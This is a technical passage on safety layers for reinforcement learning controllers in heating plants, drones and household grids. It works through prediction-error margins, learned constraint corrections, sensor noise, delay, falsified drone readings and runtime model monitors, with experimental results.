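Like POLICEd RL, layers that check or correct actions need an upper limit on the error of their model. If the constraint function is wrong about an action, an unsafe action can pass the check and reach the system.

### From prediction error to violation

In the heating example, supply must lie between 1.02 and 1.38 MW. Suppose the layer predicts 1.36 MW for a proposal, but the units deliver 1.41 MW. The proposal passes the check even though it breaks the constraint.

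A margin repairs this if the designer knows that the prediction is never off by more than 0.05 MW. The layer then accepts only predictions between 1.07 and 1.33 MW, which keeps the actual supply between 1.02 and 1.38 MW. In general, if the true value of the constraint function exceeds the predicted value ĉ by at most ε, the layer accepts an action only when ĉ + ε ≤ 0. This requires one extra addition and no solver, and the guarantee again holds for any policy.

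The margin narrows the band from 0.36 to 0.26 MW, so a layer that draws settings at random needs 7.7 draws on average instead of 5.6. In the worst case, the errors of separate units also add up. If the plant had four units that could each be off by 0.05 MW, the margin would have to be 0.20 MW on each side. The band extends only 0.18 MW on either side of demand, so no proposal would pass. An equality constraint leaves no room for a margin, so a layer with imperfect predictions cannot guarantee it.

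### Average error is not a bound

A margin for a hard constraint has to cover the largest error, but the energy studies report average errors. In their 2023 follow-up, Ceusters and colleagues give 4 kW for the CHP unit, 20 kW for the boiler, 36 kW for the heat pump and 40 kW for the hot-water store. An average of 36 kW could mean an error of 36 kW at every step, or 360 kW at every tenth step and none in between. The average limits how often large errors occur, but only loosely, since up to 72% of steps (36/50) could have an error of 50 kW or more.

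Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, build models for this purpose. They add unknown but bounded disturbances to the equations of an ordinary model, then look for the smallest bounds for which the predicted range contains every measured run. For the heating plant, such a model might predict 1.31 to 1.41 MW instead of 1.36 MW, and the layer would reject the proposal because part of this range lies outside the band.

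They also prove that the ranges stay valid when an engineer connects separately tested components in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. Four units that each come in three variants therefore need 12 component tests instead of 81 tests of complete plants. After a design change, the engineer can widen the range immediately and recalibrate it later with new measurements. The guarantee is statistical, because a finite set of measurements may not include the worst case.

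### A margin fitted to the wrong policy

Measurements of a model's errors also depend on which policy controlled the system during measurement. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* examines this for safety layers that learn their model from data. The researchers set each margin to cover about 95% of the model's errors under the policy that collected the data. The same margins covered far fewer errors under policies trained with reinforcement learning. Median coverage was 31% for a quadrotor that had to follow a path in three dimensions, and the lowest coverage on any quadrotor task was 3%.

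The policy that collected the data added very little random noise to its actions, so the state almost entirely determined them. The learning method could not separate the effect of an action from that of the state in which it occurred. In one model, the estimated effect of a motor on vertical speed even had the wrong sign. The records of a heating plant have the same weakness if its old controller always ran the units in the same combinations.

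Recalculating the margin with data from a trained policy restored coverage but made the margin 5 to 13 times as large, which used up much of the correction the motors could deliver. Collecting new data with more varied actions worked better and raised median coverage on the quadrotor tasks to between 88% and 96%.

When the researchers made the drone 5% heavier, it broke its altitude limit in every episode of both three-dimensional tasks, even with an accurate model of the original drone. The motors could change their thrust by only 10% of what the drone needed to hover, so the extra weight used half of that reserve.

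An error beyond the margin causes a violation only if the system is close to a limit. The quadrotors were close to one in at most 3% of steps, and their layer rarely failed even though 4% to 8% of errors exceeded its margins. Two simulated running robots were close to their speed limit in 69% and 99% of steps, because they were rewarded for speed. A similar or smaller share of errors exceeded their layers' margins, but those layers failed far more often.

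The researchers therefore also test the finished policy and its layer together on new episodes. For example, if at most 4 of 200 episodes are unsafe, they certify with 95% confidence that the risk per episode is at most 5%. This needs no assumption about the model, but the certificate is a chance constraint for one fixed policy. Unlike the original guarantee, which did not depend on the policy, it becomes invalid if the policy is trained further.

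### Learning the constraint functions during operation

Ceusters and colleagues responded to inaccurate constraint functions by improving them while the plant runs. They also brought the solver back, to combine OptLayer's faster learning and its ability to handle equality constraints with SafeFallback's better start. Their new method, OptLayerPolicy, works as follows:

1. The solver finds the closest safe action to the agent's proposal.
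2. If the distance is below a threshold, the layer sends this closest action.
3. If the distance is above the threshold, the layer sends the action of the fallback policy.

The reasoning is that a small correction probably preserves what was good about the proposal, while a large one produces a safe but arbitrary action. Suppose the threshold for the heating plant is 0.3 MW. A proposal of 0.9 MW from the boiler and 0.5 MW from the CHP unit misses the band by 0.02 MW, so the layer lowers the boiler to 0.88 MW, whereas SafeFallback would replace the whole action. The proposal of 1.5 and 0.8 MW is 0.69 MW from the closest safe action, so the priority rule sets the action instead.

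GreyOptLayerPolicy adds a learned correction to the constraint functions:

constraint function = designer's formula + correction learned from data.

The designer's formulas were simple curves relating each unit's control setting to its heat output. Small neural networks learned the corrections for the heat pump and the hot-water store, the two units with the largest relative errors. The layer retrained them weekly in the first month and every four weeks after that. Over two simulated years, the average error fell from 3.64% to 1.14% of the output range for the heat pump, and from 4.18% to 2.21% for the store.

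The table gives scores relative to the trained agent without a safety layer. The heat gap is the weekly total labelled "constraint tolerance" in the 2022 results.

| Safety layer | Score before training | Score after training | Heat gap after training | Mean time per step, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeFallback | 95.3% | 102.8% | 9.9% | 0.061 s |
| OptLayer | 86.1% | 103.4% | 6.1% | 0.291 s |
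| OptLayerPolicy | 92.4% | 103.2% | 6.2% | 0.257 s |
| GreyOptLayerPolicy | 92.2% | 104.9% | 6.5% | 1.944 s |

The fallback improved performance at the start, and the learned corrections improved the final score. The difference between 104.9% and 103.4% is weak evidence because it is only a little larger than the changes of up to 1% between the group's two experiments with the same methods.

The more accurate constraint functions did not reduce the heat gap. One reason may be that most of this gap comes from the simulator's missing low-level controllers. According to Ceusters and colleagues, another reason is that a trained agent pushes the plant to the limit of its heat constraint and exploits any remaining error in the constraint functions. The average error on ordinary data therefore understates the error when the trained agent runs the plant. The running robots had more failures than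 the quadrotors for the same reason.

Nothing limits the error of the neural networks either. They learn from the actions the layer has sent, so their accuracy for other actions is unknown. GreyOptLayerPolicy therefore enforces its current estimate of the constraint at every step, and the constraint is hard only if that estimate is right.

The corrections don't need a solver. Most of GreyOptLayerPolicy's computing time comes from having neural networks inside the optimisation problem. SafeFallback could add the same networks to its check and evaluate them once per proposal, although nobody appears to have tested this combination.

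### Four houses behind one safety layer

In *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control*, Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) tested OptLayerPolicy on real equipment that reproduced the electrical circuits of four houses, each with a battery and solar panels. Electric heaters imitated the household's consumption and a charging car. A controller chose the power for the battery and the car every fifteen minutes. Every five seconds, the safety layer solved an optimisation problem and corrected these settings if the house would otherwise exchange more than 9.2 kW with the grid.

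Four controllers took turns in the houses, changing every day, until each had run for 12 days in each house. All four used the same safety layer, but the energy drawn or fed in above the limit differed greatly:

| Controller | Energy above the limit | Equivalent time at 1 kW above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 27.1 Wh | 1.6 minutes |
| Model predictive control | 295.5 Wh | 18 minutes |
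| Fixed rules | 408.4 Wh | 25 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning | 593.9 Wh | 36 minutes |

If the guarantee had held regardless of policy, all four figures would have been zero. They are small (the reinforcement learning agent imported 992 kWh overall), but the total for reinforcement learning was 22 times that for the decision tree. The layer's protection depended on how often a controller put the house in situations that the layer's equations described badly. The decision tree, which Ruddick and colleagues had optimised in a simulator, charged the car at lower power and rarely needed correcting.

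Most of the excess came from the batteries. Two of them stopped discharging at 5% charge, and one of these lost 500 W at 10%. Another could not resume discharging below 10% until it had charged again. Ruddick and colleagues found none of this in the manufacturers' documentation. Suppose the household uses 4 kW, the car charges at 7.4 kW, and the layer predicts that the battery will supply 2.5 kW. The predicted grid power is then 8.9 kW, which is allowed. If the battery supplies nothing, the house draws 11.4 kW from the grid. Solving the problem again five seconds later does not help, because the calculation uses the same wrong battery model.

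Ruddick and colleagues list the other causes in order of importance:

- The heaters' power differed from its setting by 150 to 200 W, partly because they stood outdoors and their output changed as they warmed up.
- The measurements came from devices with different clocks and sampling rates, which caused large but brief errors when a cloud passed or a load changed.
- The remaining equations were off by 10 to 20 W in normal operation, and by more for up to 40 seconds after one battery received a new setting.

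A margin of 250 W would cover the heaters and the ordinary model error, but not 2.5 kW of missing battery power. To cover that, the designer would have to ignore the battery's contribution or measure how the battery behaves at low charge.

One mistake does not appear in the table. The layer limited active power, the part that does useful work, but a circuit breaker responds to the total current, which also depends on reactive power. The heaters' control equipment caused more reactive power than expected, and the main breaker of one house blew. Ruddick and colleagues then rewrote the constraint and found that the breaker's limit of 9.2 kilovolt-amperes corresponded to only about 8.7 kW of active power. Before the change, the layer could have enforced its constraint perfectly and still overloaded the breaker.

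The solver caused only a small part of the problem. It failed in about 0.03% of its runs, for reasons that Ruddick and colleagues could not identify. A layer that only checks actions would avoid these failures, but the errors in the battery model and heater calibration, and the omission of reactive power, would affect it just as much.

Neither a total in watt-hours nor the average heat gap shows how far the limit was exceeded at any moment. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) recommends reporting violations in the same terms as the guarantee. Ruddick and colleagues plotted the number and size of the excesses alongside the total.

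### When the measurements are wrong

Even a perfect constraint function can give a wrong answer if it receives the wrong state. Ceusters et al. and Ruddick et al. both leave noisy and faulty measurements to future work. For bounded noise, the remedy is to accept an action only if it passes the check in every state consistent with the measurement.

Suppose the heat meter reads a demand of 1.2 MW but may be off by 0.03 MW, so true demand lies between 1.17 and 1.23 MW. The upper edge of the band could then be as low as 1.35 MW, and the lower edge as high as 1.05 MW. The 0.05 MW margin for the heat prediction narrows the band further at each edge, so the layer can accept only predictions between about 1.10 and 1.30 MW, little more than half the original band.

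*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) addresses cameras and other sensors whose errors have no known limit. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of possible states that contains the true state with a probability the designer chooses. The shield permits an action only if it is safe for every state in the set. The set can still miss the true state, so the result is a chance constraint.

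Errors in the model can do more harm than measurement noise. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to relieve overloads in a simulation of a real German grid. With an accurate grid model, it reduced the total size of the violations by 98.9%, and measurement noise hardly changed this. Random errors of about 5% in the properties of the power lines did more harm, although the controller still removed most of the violations. The controller has no safety layer, and it left some violations even with an accurate model.

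#### Delay

A measurement can be accurate but old. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) compute shields for a car whose sensor data arrive up to three half-second steps late. The shield has a record of the car's actions since the last measurement, but not of a pedestrian's movements. In their model a pedestrian can move 1 m per step in any direction, so after three steps the pedestrian may be up to 3 m from the observed position. The shield permits an action only if it is safe for all these positions, so the car brakes earlier as the delay grows.

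In a driving simulator, the shields prevented collisions with another car in every scenario tested, and the pedestrian scenario had no violations. Computing the pedestrian shield took 0.8 seconds for no delay and 119 seconds for a delay of three steps. The shields are computed in advance, so the layer still needs no solver at run time.

#### Falsified readings

An attacker can choose the error that does the most damage. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) flew a real drone that had to stay within 3 m of the centre of an area in each direction. They ran an ordinary safety filter but altered one of its position readings. When they multiplied the reading by 0.25, a drone at the 3 m boundary appeared to be at 0.75 m, and the drone left the permitted area. It also left when they fixed the reading at 2.5 m or shifted it by 1.5 m, but not when they added random noise.

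Their remedy uses two copies of each position and speed reading, and assumes that an attacker controls at most one of the eight. The filter works as follows:

1. It leaves out one reading at a time and looks for states that agree with the recent history of the remaining readings, apart from bounded noise.
2. It keeps every state that it finds, because it cannot be sure which reading is false.
3. It chooses the action closest to the proposal that is safe for all these states, with a margin for the noise.

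When the researchers switched this filter on, the drone returned to the permitted area and stayed there under all four attacks. In these tests, both copies came from the same sensors, and the attack altered one copy in software. The method solves several linear programs and a quadratic program at every step. A layer that only checks actions could apply the same principle by testing each proposed action in every plausible state, but it would still have to find those states.

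The theorem also assumes that the quadratic program always has a solution. If two plausible states require opposite corrections, no action is safe for both. In that case, Tan and colleagues command the drone to stop, which is cautious, but the proof does not cover it.

### Updating the model and noticing when it fails

A margin that covers every possible error from the start can leave the agent with few permitted actions. Several methods therefore begin with a wide range of possible models and narrow it as data arrive. The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) permits only behaviour that is safe under every model still consistent with the data. The researchers show that shields based on a single best estimate can permit unsafe behaviour. For instance, an action that has succeeded 100 times in a row has an estimated failure rate of zero, but an action that fails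 3% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of producing the same record.

Every conclusion from noisy data can be wrong, and these risks add up. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) limits the total probability of error with a fixed safety budget. If the budget were 1% and each update of the model used 0.1%, the shield could make ten updates. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) applies a similar idea to a real drone. The method refines its estimate of outside disturbances during training and recomputes the safe sets from the new estimate, which restricts the agent less.

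A layer can also test at run time whether its model still matches the environment. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses monitors that a theorem prover derives from the verified model. A monitor checks whether the model allows the transition from the previous state to the current one, which only requires evaluating a function.

A monitor may detect a wrong model too late. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) points out that a layer can discard a bad control decision before it reaches the motors, but can detect a wrong model only from its physical effects. Suppose the model in the braking example assumes braking at 5 m/s², but a wet road limits it to 4 m/s². The layer starts full braking from 10 m/s at a distance of 10 m. After 0.1 seconds the speed is 9.6 m/s instead of 9.5 m/s, and the monitor reports an error. By then the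 vehicle needs 11.5 m to stop and has 9 m left. If the vehicle had briefly tested its brakes at 20 m, the layer could have switched to the longer stopping distance in time.

For the four houses, a late warning would have been much more useful. A monitor that compared each battery's commanded and measured power could have detected the missing 2.5 kW after one five-second interval, and the layer could then have reduced the car's charging power. In the example above, the house would have exceeded its limit by 2.2 kW for five seconds, or about 3 Wh.
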